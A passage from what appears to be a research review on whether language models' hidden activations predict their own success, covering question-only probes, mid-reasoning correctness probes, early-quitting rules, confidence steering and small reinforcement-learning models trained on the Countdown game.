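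The success probe captured more than how hard people find a problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that it predicted whether GPT-OSS-20B's most common answer out of five would be correct better than the actual human difficulty scores did, at each of the model's three reasoning effort settings (low, medium and high). As effort increased, the correlation between the probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. The model still wrote longer chains of reasoning for problems that people find hard, including ones it could solve reliably.

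More effort also seemed to make success harder to predict. Averaged over three test sets, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. A two-layer probe scored 0.76 at high effort, and Lugoloobi and colleagues took this to mean that the signal was still there in a form that a linear probe can't read. The separate results don't support that very well:

| Test set | Linear, low effort | Linear, high effort | Two-layer, high effort |
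|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.375 | 0.858 |

At high effort, the linear probe outperformed the two-layer probe on MATH (a large set of competition problems) and GSM8K. The two-layer probe's lead comes entirely from AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. The model solved all but two of them (93.3%) at high effort, so each probe's AUROC depends on where it happened to rank those two.

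The AMC results are better evidence that success became harder to predict, because that test set has almost 3,000 problems. The linear probe's score there fell from 0.793 to 0.691. The score of the predictor based on word frequencies also fell, from 0.692 to 0.625, so the failures that remain at high effort may be harder to predict by any method. There was no decline on MATH.

Several of these models, unlike those tested on trivia, were trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Alibaba used GRPO for its instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math models, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS to reason.

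### Code and chains of reasoning

Code is useful to study here because success can be measured by running tests. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave 444 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an instruction-tuned model from Alibaba. The model's first attempt passed the tests on 40% of the tasks. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted which first attempts would pass with an AUROC of 0.881.

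Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. To find out how much of the probe's success came from length, Di Cicco removed it from the activations. For each of the 2,560 numbers in the activation, he fitted a straight line that predicts the number from the prompt's length L, and subtracted the prediction:

h′_j = h_j − (a_j + b_j·L)

Here h_j is the j-th number, and a_j and b_j come from the training tasks only. A new probe trained on what was left scored 0.842, so length explains little of the result.

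However, length is a fairly easy baseline to beat. On the same benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether at least one of five attempts would pass. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, word frequencies alone scored 0.86 and a linear probe scored 0.91. For an R1-Distill model, word frequencies scored slightly higher than the probe, 0.83 against 0.81. Di Cicco used different models and a different measure of success, but these results suggest that a task's wording predicts success much better than its length does. Di Cicco also limited each attempt to 1,024 tokens, so the probe might partly be predicting which programs would exceed that limit.

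A model may need hundreds of tokens of reasoning to answer a mathematics problem. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the success of that reasoning can be predicted before it begins. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are general instruction-tuned models rather than reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. For each model and each of three problem sets, they built a test set of 1,000 problems, half of which the model had solved, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Their probe was a small neural network with three intermediate layers. They compared it with BERT, an older and much smaller language model, which they trained to make the same prediction from the text.

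| Model and problem set | Probe accuracy | BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra (AQuA) | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama, olympiad | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Llama, Chinese school exercises | 69.1% | 66.2% |
| Mistral, algebra (AQuA) | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Mistral, olympiad | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral, Chinese school exercises | 67.1% | 65.5% |

The probe was more accurate in every comparison, but some of the margins are small. With 1,000 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the smallest margin is 1.6 points. The algebra and olympiad results for Llama are more convincing, and they are unlikely to come from an answer the model had already worked out in its activations. Without reasoning, Llama solved only 9% of the algebra problems and 18% of the olympiad ones, compared with 50% of each with reasoning. Afzal and colleagues also tested probes on partly written reasoning,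 but those results need separate treatment because the probe's input then reflects work the model has already done.

### Difficulty or the model's own chances

Di Cicco's experiment suggests that question-only probes are unlikely to succeed because of length. Topic and general difficulty are harder to exclude, and how much they explain varies between models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared probes with the best of several predictors that used only features of the question, including in some cases its expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probes' advantage was about 3 percentage points of accuracy or less, which was within the noise. On two other sets of factual questions, the advantage was 21 to 25 points for Llama 3.2 3B, two to six times Qwen's on the same questions.

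Kazei suggests a possible reason. Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and Alibaba's report on Qwen3 describes no similar training. If that explanation is right, developers can strengthen a model's forecast of success by training it to refuse such questions, without a critic. Model size doesn't seem to be the reason, since Qwen3-4B gave nearly the same result as the smaller Qwen.

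A probe that beats a text-based predictor may still be measuring how hard the question is in general, not the model's own chance of success. Any good language model has to understand the question, and its activations may encode general difficulty better than word counts or BERT can. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that early in a model's reasoning, activations added little to predictions across different questions once the baseline included question difficulty.

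Testing for policy dependence requires two models that fail on different questions. Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test. They trained P(IK) in two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining data, then looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average estimate was 46% on questions that only A got right and 41% on those that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 41% and 48%. Each model's average estimate was higher on the questions that only it got right, but only by 5 to 7 points.

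Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with fixed models in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would answer a question correctly, one using Llama's own activations and others using the activations of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B as they read the same question. They then repeated this to predict Gemma's and Qwen's success. If a model's activations contain information about its own chances of success that other models' activations lack, the probe trained on its own activations should be more accurate.

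On the full test sets, it mostly didn't. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and about 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe on Gemma's activations could predict Llama's success by predicting Gemma's. To remove this shortcut, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

On factual questions, each model's own activations now gave better predictions than the other models' did on all three datasets. The advantage was small. It was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers, for the three original models in a version of the experiment that also included the larger Qwen-3-32B. Gemma had the largest advantage on TriviaQA, and the reported figures imply that its own probe scored only about 0.53 on these questions, compared with about 0.75 on the full set. Some of that drop is expected,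 because models tend to disagree on questions where they are unsure. Even so, most of what the probe had learned was apparently shared between models.

In mathematics, a model's own activations predicted its success no better than other models' activations did. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, the other models' activations often predicted it better. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on factual questions depends on what a particular model has memorized, while success in mathematics depends more on the structure of the problem, which any model can detect. Consistent with this, the advantage of a model's own activations on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, where models are thought to retrieve facts.

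*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also found little self-knowledge. The researchers trained one language model on records of many models' right and wrong answers. It predicted other models' success as accurately as its own, and it did better than models trained to predict only their own success.

Lugoloobi and colleagues' results are weak evidence that mathematics probes do carry some information about particular models. They trained a probe for each of five models and sent each MATH problem to the model with the highest predicted chance of success, ignoring cost. This gave 93.0% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for the best single model. If the probes measured only difficulty shared across models, there would be little reason to send any problem to a weaker model. But the gain is only one percentage point, and it could also arise if some models generally do better on easy problems.

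General difficulty therefore explains most of the success of these question-only probes in mathematics and much of it on factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues studied general instruction-tuned models, so reinforcement learning on mathematics might still create a forecast more specific to the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2.5-7B, using a probe to predict each version's own success on MATH. The AUROC was 0.77 for the pretrained version, 0.84 for the instruction-tuned version, 0.85 for the version specialized in mathematics and 0.74 for R1-Distill. Most of the signal is thus present before any post-training. The differences between versions are hard to interpret because each version fails on a different set of problems.

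*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) tracked probes for problem difficulty through a GRPO run. Probes for human difficulty on AMC problems stayed about as accurate or improved. Probes for difficulty scores derived from language models' results on GSM8K got worse in the early and middle layers, by up to 50%. This is the opposite of what might be expected from a model that was building a value estimate. However, the GSM8K scores stayed fixed while the value of each problem changed as the model improved, so a probe for the model's current success rate could have behaved differently.

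## Judging answers partway through a chain of reasoning

A probe that uses only activations from the question has to predict the result of the whole attempt. Once the model starts reasoning, its activations also reflect the work done so far, so a probe may be able to measure how well that work is going. Reasoning models are useful for testing this because they often reach an answer, re-examine it and try another approach. Zhang and colleagues used these intermediate answers to test whether the activations contain information about correctness before the model finishes.

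### Cutting a trace into answers

A trace is the text a model writes while it reasons about a problem. Zhang and colleagues split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check", which usually marks a change of approach. They gave the chunks and the true answer to another model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which extracted any answer each chunk reached and marked it right or wrong. They merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one.

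Suppose a model gets 12, writes "Wait, I missed a case", gets 14, and then reaches 14 again by another method. If 14 is correct, the trace yields three chunks labeled wrong, right and right. The probe learns to predict each chunk's label from the final-layer activation at the chunk's last token.

The probe's target is whether the current answer is correct, which is not quite the same as value, the expected final reward that a critic would predict. The answer after the first chunk is wrong, but the model may be very likely to cover the missed case later, so the chance of eventual success could be 0.9. A model can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

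### How well the probe did

Zhang and colleagues tested five R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, MATH, AIME and a set of logic puzzles called KnowLogic. They report AUROCs above 0.7 whenever a probe was trained and tested on the same dataset, though their table gives 0.67 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on KnowLogic. The best result was above 0.9, for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME. That figure is rough because the test had only 104 chunks from 25 problems, and chunks from the same problem aren't independent.

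Calibration was mostly good. The error was below 0.1 for 18 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, although the paper's text describes the errors as below 0.1. The largest error was 0.14, for the smallest model on AIME.

For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on MATH did as well on GSM8K (0.83) as a probe trained on GSM8K itself (0.82). It scored only 0.63 on the logic puzzles, but a probe trained on those puzzles scored just 0.67, so the low score mostly reflects how little any probe could extract there rather than a failure to transfer. The QwQ-32B results are stranger, since its MATH probe scored 0.76 on the logic puzzles but 0.55, close to guessing, on GSM8K.

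The activations also carried some information about correctness before the model had written the answer. Using R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on activations from the ends of earlier paragraphs in each chunk. Its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through, 69% halfway and 79% at its peak. Always predicting "correct" would do about as well as the probe at its best, because about 77% of the training chunks had correct answers. The more informative result is that both accuracy and AUROC rose early, changed little through the middle and rose again just before the answer. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that the part of a model's confidence that tracks correctness is concentrated near the end of a trace.

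Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the model early. Their program checked each intermediate answer and accepted the first one that the probe scored above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, R1-Distill-Llama-8B used about 24% fewer tokens on MATH, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.

### Whether reasoning training strengthens the signal

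When Zhang and colleagues ran the same method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no training in long reasoning, the probe did much worse than on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens a model's ability to verify its own answers.

Even if that's right, it says little about reinforcement learning. The R1-Distill models learned to reason by imitating R1's text, and only QwQ-32B had reinforcement learning of its own. The closest comparison in the data is between QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which are the same size. One can compare them by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better:

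| Dataset | QwQ-32B (reinforcement learning) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (imitation) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| MATH | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| AIME | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| KnowLogic | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The model trained by imitation scores better on three of the four, so there's no sign that reinforcement learning helps. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning weakens the signal, because the two models produce different traces with different shares of correct answers.

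The comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has another problem: the text changes along with the model. The instruct model writes one short solution, so its probe used the last token of the whole output, whereas the reasoning model's probe used many chunks per problem. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by also scoring the reasoning model's probe on final answers alone, but that probe was trained on 6,259 chunks, while the instruct model's probe had at most 1,000 examples, one per problem.

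Other researchers have since found strong signals in ordinary instruct models. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained linear probes on the last token of complete solutions to MATH problems. On 200 new problems, the AUROC was 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 0.85 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. (R1-Distill-Qwen-7B too learned by imitation, although they describe it as trained by reinforcement learning.) The scores are unstable; another analysis of Qwen2.5-3B, on 89 traces, gave 0.80. Still, probes can clearly work on models without long reasoning training.

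Yuan and colleagues also sampled several solutions to each problem and compared right and wrong ones within the same problem, which rules out the problem's difficulty as an explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's average error score was 0.56 for wrong solutions and 0.36 for right ones. They found no significant difference for the distilled model, but they had only 14 problems to test it on.

### Position in the trace as a rival explanation

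A probe could predict correctness from how much the model has written, without assessing the reasoning. Models tend to write more when they get the answer wrong. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), output length alone predicted correctness on 500 MATH problems with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 across eight models. The average was 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for the others.

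The final length is unknown while the model is still writing, but the activations may contain a rough estimate of it. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2026), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, divided traces into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a token came from. The probes were right about 30% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and the best probe for Qwen3-4B reached 36%. If a model is 4,000 tokens in and its activations indicate that it is 40% done, the expected length is 10,000 tokens, which on many datasets is already a sign that the answer may be wrong.

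These progress probes may be fairly crude. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues caution that they could reflect a token's position and the typical length of a trace more than how much work remains. On benchmark traces of up to 16,000 tokens from DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model trained by reinforcement learning, the best probe's estimate of progress was off by 15.7 percentage points on average, compared with 18.5 for an estimate made by dividing the number of tokens so far by the benchmark's average trace length.

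Two of Zhang and colleagues' results are evidence against the view that the probe tracks only position. For about the same number of tokens, accuracy was 87.4% when the probe decided when to stop and roughly 82.5% when a rule always stopped after a fixed number of chunks. If the probe had tracked only the number of chunks so far, the two should have done equally well. The probe's transfer from MATH to GSM8K is also hard to explain by length. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, length transferred worst of the signals measured, and its AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 on a new benchmark in all eight models.

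However, a trace has many visible features besides its length. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with a classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked and where the final answer appeared. On Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both, while the text classifier's was 0.78 and 0.77. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the prediction, so the activations contain a little information that those features miss.

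Yuan and colleagues reported a much bigger gap for the first step of Qwen2.5-3B's solutions, 0.79 for the probe and 0.59 for the text, and concluded that the model conceals what it knows. Their text classifier was linear and used word frequencies. Subhnil and colleagues found that a linear classifier did worse than a more flexible one given the same text features, so some of Yuan and colleagues' gap may come from a weak baseline.

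### Quitting when the value is too low

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, treat the probe explicitly as a value estimate. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and quitting earns a fixed reward between them, which stands for the worth of passing the question to a person or a stronger model. Their rule is to quit at the first token where

V(s_t) < r_quit

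If quitting is worth 0.3 and the attempt has a 0.2 chance of success, stopping gains 0.1 more on average than finishing. With exact values, the rule never does worse than always finishing.

However, the rule can make the model quit too early, because V is the value of always continuing to the end. Suppose quitting is worth 0.5, the current value is 0.45, and the next step leads with equal probability to a value of 0.9 or 0. Under the rule, the model quits and gets 0.5. Taking one more step and quitting only if the value falls to 0 would give an average of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. Davidov and colleagues include a term for this lost chance of recovery when they compare their rule with quitting at a fixed position.

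To estimate V, they train a two-layer probe on the activation at every token of many completed attempts. Every token in an attempt gets the same label R, the final reward, and the probe's output p is penalized by

−R·log p − (1 − R)·log(1 − p)

If 30 of 100 attempts that pass through similar activations succeed, the total penalty is smallest at p = 0.3, the observed success rate. Labeling by final outcome avoids the mismatch in Zhang and colleagues' labels, because a wrong intermediate answer that the model later corrects counts as part of a success.

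Davidov and colleagues tested the method on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. They set the threshold so that the program quit 90% of the time and measured accuracy on the attempts that remained:

| Model | Never quitting | Best rule that decides at one fixed point | Quitting at any token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 43% | 75% | 91% |

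A probe trained on GSM8K did nearly as well on these problems as one trained on OlympiadBench. The rules in the middle column were applied either before the answer began or after 100 tokens, so the new method could use far more of the solution. It may also have benefited from the link between length and failure, because none of the competing rules could take into account that a trace was running long. The threshold was set from a target rate of quitting, so the result depended only on how the probe ranked the attempts and would have been the same even if its outputs were badly miscalibrated as values.

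Subhnil and colleagues tested more directly whether probes track value. They stopped the Qwen3 models at many points in each trace, sampled several continuations, and used the fraction that reached the right answer as an estimate of V. Some wrong traces were still recoverable near the end, meaning that more than 10% of continuations succeeded. Others were doomed, having passed a step after which almost no continuations succeeded. A value estimate should be higher for the recoverable traces, but in the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on final outcomes scored the doomed trace higher in 76% of pairs. One possible explanation is that the model has settled on its mistake in a doomed trace but not in a recoverable one, and the probe is detecting how settled the reasoning looks.

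A probe trained on the sampled success rates reversed this order, scoring the doomed trace higher in only 40% of pairs. The two probes differed in several other ways, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal. Another probe, trained on success rates from traces that had been recoverable at the start, was less accurate than predicting zero everywhere. Even a perfect probe can have a larger average error than a constant zero, though. If the true value is 0.05 and the estimate comes from eight continuations, the perfect probe's average error would be about 0.066, and the constant zero's would be 0.05. But Subhnil and colleagues also found that no single probe located the fatal step better than a rule that always guessed a point about the same fraction of the way through the trace. A critic that assigns credit to individual steps would need to be more accurate than this rule.

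### Whether the model uses the signal

In all these methods, an outside program reads the probe's output and acts on it. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models themselves make little use of this information, because the models overthink, continuing to check answers that the probe already scores as almost certainly right.

Overthinking would be a sign of an unused signal only if training had given the model some reason to be brief. If training rewards only a correct final answer and doesn't discount later rewards, extra tokens don't reduce the reward. A model that accurately estimated its chance of being right at 0.9 would still have a reason to check its work, because checking might raise the chance to 0.95. The distilled models also learned from R1's long traces, so they may be imitating its habit of checking, regardless of what their own activations contain.

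There is better evidence about short answers. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence after answering a trivia question. The model might work out the rating only when asked, or it might evaluate the answer automatically and retrieve the result later. To test which it does, they intervened at the line break right after the answer. A language model's activations depend only on the text so far, so at that point they can't be affected by the coming request for a rating.

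Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25, while steering at the token just before the rating worked best at layers 30 to 35. This order is consistent with the model storing the evaluation first and reading it out later. When the researchers replaced the line-break activation from a high-confidence question with one from a low-confidence question, the rating fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Blocking information flow from the line break to the rating position changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking it from the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did.

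Line-break activations explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for measures based on token probabilities, so the stored signal isn't just a record of how probable the answer's words were. Steering just before the answer had no effect on the rating, so the model doesn't seem to use its question-only forecast when it states its confidence. A probe could also read correctness at the token after the line break, but steering there had no effect, so that signal was decodable but unused. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, most of the experiments again pointed to the position after the answer, but the signal was also spread across the reasoning, and disrupting that one position had little effect.

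Signals related to the ratings a model reports also affect its decisions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. Steering the model from low to high confidence cut abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%. The steering direction came from contrasting questions that differed in the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so it may partly reflect a preference for answering.

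Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed a model its own trivia answers and asked whether they were right. A probe at the line break predicted which wrong answers the model would reject (AUROC 0.96) better than the best predictor based on the model's outputs (0.72). Restoring the original line-break activation after corrupting the answer also restored the model's ability to detect errors.

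None of these results involve choosing the next step partway through a long solution. Yuan and colleagues tried to improve solutions by steering along the probe's direction and by inserting activations from correct traces. Steering raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and some insertions made the output incoherent. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a 3-million-parameter model they trained on examples of backtracking search in a number puzzle. Probes predicted success with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of a trace, but steering along the probes' directions didn't reliably help.

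Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, but a failure to improve accuracy is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the signal. Raising a value estimate doesn't improve the solution, and a model that relied on the estimate might do worse because it would stop checking for mistakes. The relevant test is whether the model's choices change, and steering Qwen3-8B did change how often it backtracked. Nwadike and colleagues also point out that the final layer, which Zhang and colleagues probed, is a poor place to look for such effects because most of the computation at that token has already happened.

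## Small models trained by reinforcement learning on an arithmetic game

QwQ-32B and the R1-Distill models differ in many ways besides whether they had reinforcement learning of their own, so comparing them can't isolate what reinforcement learning does to a model's activations. Training one small model on one task and examining it before and after gives a cleaner comparison. Researchers often use Countdown for this, an arithmetic game in which the player combines three or four given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28. The model tried 40 − 14 + 20 = 46, 40 + 14 − 20 = 34 and 40 + 14 + 20 = 74 before finding 40 × 14 ÷ 20 = 28.

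A few lines of code can check any Countdown answer exactly, so the labels for a probe contain no grading mistakes. But correctness and reward always agree in this game, so it can't show which of the two a signal follows. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) adds that the space of possible solutions is small enough to analyze. In that study, Qwen-2.5-3B at first wrote out its checks, such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in reinforcement learning, it stopped commenting and tried one solution after another until it reached the right one. If the model still evaluates each attempt at that stage, evidence of this has to come from its activations.

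### How one model checks its equations

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with the recipe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rewarding correct answers and the right format. Their settings include a learning rate for a critic, so they apparently used PPO with a separate critic instead of GRPO. The model is therefore a poor test of whether a critic emerges in critic-free training, but is still useful for studying how a model checks its own work. Training had made its output so uniform that it followed every attempt with either "(this works)" or, if the target was 28, "(not 28)", so the researchers could examine the activations just before the verdict.

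They first worked from the top down, starting near the model's output. Each layer has a feed-forward block, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = m₁·v₁ + m₂·v₂ + …

Training sets the vectors v, and the current input determines the strengths m. Lee and colleagues trained linear probes to separate right attempts from wrong ones, usually with over 90% accuracy after the first few layers. In each layer, they then picked the 50 feed-forward vectors closest to the probe's "solved" direction and the 50 closest to its "unsolved" direction. Many of these vectors were close to the model's vectors for words about success or failure. Some "solved" vectors were near "yes", "exactly" and "correct", and some "unsolved" ones were near Chinese words for "failed" and "not enough". Reversing a vector often reversed its meaning. For example, a vector near "optimism" and "relief" was near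 "failure" when reversed.

Setting the "solved" vectors to zero weakened the model's verdict on correct attempts. The probability of "this" fell from 0.98 to between 0.51 and 0.70 (the paper gives several figures), but it remained the most likely next word. Zeroing the "unsolved" vectors as well made the model miss correct solutions more often. In this architecture an inactive vector keeps a small negative strength, so an inactive "unsolved" vector pushes slightly toward success, and zeroing it removes that push.

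The bottom-up analysis started from the prompt, which contains the target number. A model could check an attempt by comparing its result with the target. It would need attention heads for this, because they carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 put at least 10% of their attention on the target when the model had just reached that number. Switching off all 33 almost always stopped the model from accepting correct solutions.

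Lee and colleagues ranked these heads by how strongly their weights would activate the "solved" vectors, and switched them off one by one. Switching off three heads, all in layer 17, was enough to make the model reject its correct solutions nearly every time and keep searching, on 300 problems it had originally solved. The activations of most of the strongest "solved" vectors also dropped to around zero or below, which connects the two analyses. The heads bring in information about the target, and the feed-forward vectors help the model use a match to judge that the problem is solved.

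This is probably only part of the mechanism, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Other ways of ranking the heads gave different and larger sets that also disabled checking, though one of the three layer-17 heads appeared in every set.

Lee and colleagues found similar components in Qwen2.5-3B before reinforcement learning, using five worked examples in the prompt so that it followed the same format. Switching off the heads that look back at the target again disrupted checking almost every time, but switching off only the three layer-17 heads had less effect. They suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model that learned by imitation, they had to switch off 351 of 1,920 heads to disrupt checking. Even then, the model mostly rejected a correct solution and soon corrected itself, so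 its checking seems to be much more spread out.

### Checking an answer and forecasting a reward

When the model is about to write its verdict, "this" or "not", the result of its attempt is already in the text. Reaching the verdict only requires comparing two numbers, while a critic has to predict something that hasn't happened yet. As with the intermediate answers in longer traces, a failed attempt can still have a high value, because the model can keep trying. Lee and colleagues trained their probes on the verdict, so the probes' high accuracy doesn't show that the activations also contain an estimate of value.

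The check influences what the model does next, because it determines whether the search ends. In one example, adding the probe's "solved" direction made the model label 52 a success when the target was 46. This is better evidence that the model uses the probed information to choose its next step than most correctness probes can provide. But it applies to a narrow kind of checking, because few problems state the number that the answer must match.

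### Correctness before and after reinforcement learning

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes correctness easier or harder to decode. The paper is a student report for a Stanford course and studies very small models, so it is weaker evidence than a larger study would be. Most of it concerns Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 0.5 billion parameters.

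They started from a version that had learned Countdown by supervised fine-tuning and gave it 100 steps of RLOO, a critic-free method whose baseline is the average reward of the other answers to the same question. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong but readable equation 0.1, and anything else 0. Accuracy on 50 test problems rose from 28.6% to 53.5%. They trained linear probes on the activations from both versions to predict whether the next answer would be correct, and evaluated them on 406 other problems:

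| Where the probe reads | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| End of the reasoning, just before the answer | 0.904 | 0.980 |
| Confident phrases such as "this works" | 0.887 | 0.852 |
| Random positions in the reasoning | 0.562 | 0.562 |

Correctness became easier to decode at the end of the reasoning and slightly harder at the confident phrases. Yeung and Ramaswamy write that the signal got stronger at every level they measured, but the second row contradicts this. The average AUROC within individual problems also rose, from 0.882 to 0.927, so differences in difficulty between problems don't fully explain the gain at the end.

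The last row matters more for whether the models have hidden critics, because a value estimate should be available throughout the reasoning. At random positions, the probe did little better than guessing, and training made no difference. A single probe may work poorly on such a mixture of early and late positions. Still, the pattern looks more like a model getting better at checking an equation it has found than one learning to predict its reward.

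Most of the signal was present before reinforcement learning. A probe trained on the earlier version had an AUROC of 0.953 on the later one, higher than probes scored on the earlier version itself. So an existing direction separated right from wrong answers better after training. The representation may have sharpened, or the later model's right and wrong solutions may differ more. Probing both versions on the same solutions would help to separate these explanations. The repeat with a 1.5-billion-parameter model doesn't show which is right, because the report gives its AUROC after training, 0.974, but not before.

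Yeung and Ramaswamy also looked for the kind of concealed knowledge that Yuan and colleagues describe. Because of a setting in the evaluation software, the 0.5B model often kept writing after its first answer and gave more answers. In 490 attempts, the first answer was right and the last was wrong. In these attempts, the probe's average score fell from 0.86 at the first answer to 0.15 at the last, not far above the 0.09 for attempts in which both answers were wrong. The activations reflected the current answer and showed little sign of a lasting record that the earlier one had been right.

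### Other comparisons across training

A longer series of checkpoints showed no improvement in detecting mistakes. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined 13 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2-1B from a 2,600-step reinforcement learning run. They took correct solutions to grade-school word problems, planted an arithmetic mistake in an early step, and let the model write the rest. They then tested whether probes could detect the mistake at a later step that depended on it. When the mistake was adding 3 to a number, the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 with no clear trend, while the model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Results were similarly flat for two other kinds of mistake.

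This doesn't directly contradict the Stanford result. The earliest checkpoint came after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and the whole Stanford run lasted only 100, so Bangera and Gupta would have missed a rapid early change. The gain in accuracy was also much smaller, and detecting a planted mistake is a different task from judging one's own answer. Their method did detect some effects of training. At the final answer token, a probe could distinguish early checkpoints from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93, though at the reasoning steps it was close to chance.

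Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, report a clearer advantage for reinforcement learning, but they compared different models. They averaged the change in activations from the start to the end of the reasoning, separately for right and wrong solutions, and scored each new solution by its distance from the "right" average. This helped two models tuned by reinforcement learning choose among their own answers, but did little for two trained by imitation. They suggest that imitation gives a model no negative examples, so it never learns to represent wrong reasoning distinctly. This is plausible, but some of their evidence is an accuracy of 80.0% against 76.7% on a set of 30 competition problems, a difference of one problem.

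Reusing a probe fitted before training can make information seem harder to decode than it is. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a model through GRPO on programming tasks, using probes to decode which label the prompt had paired with which item. The accuracy of a probe fitted before training fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. These probes don't measure correctness, but the same problem could affect probes that do.

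*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* avoids this by refitting its difficulty probes at every checkpoint. Its GRPO run raised accuracy on MATH problems from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%, and checkpoints with better probes for human difficulty tended to be more accurate than the overall trend predicted. This correlation comes from a single run, and human difficulty is a different measure from the model's own chance of success.

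### Selecting answers with the probe

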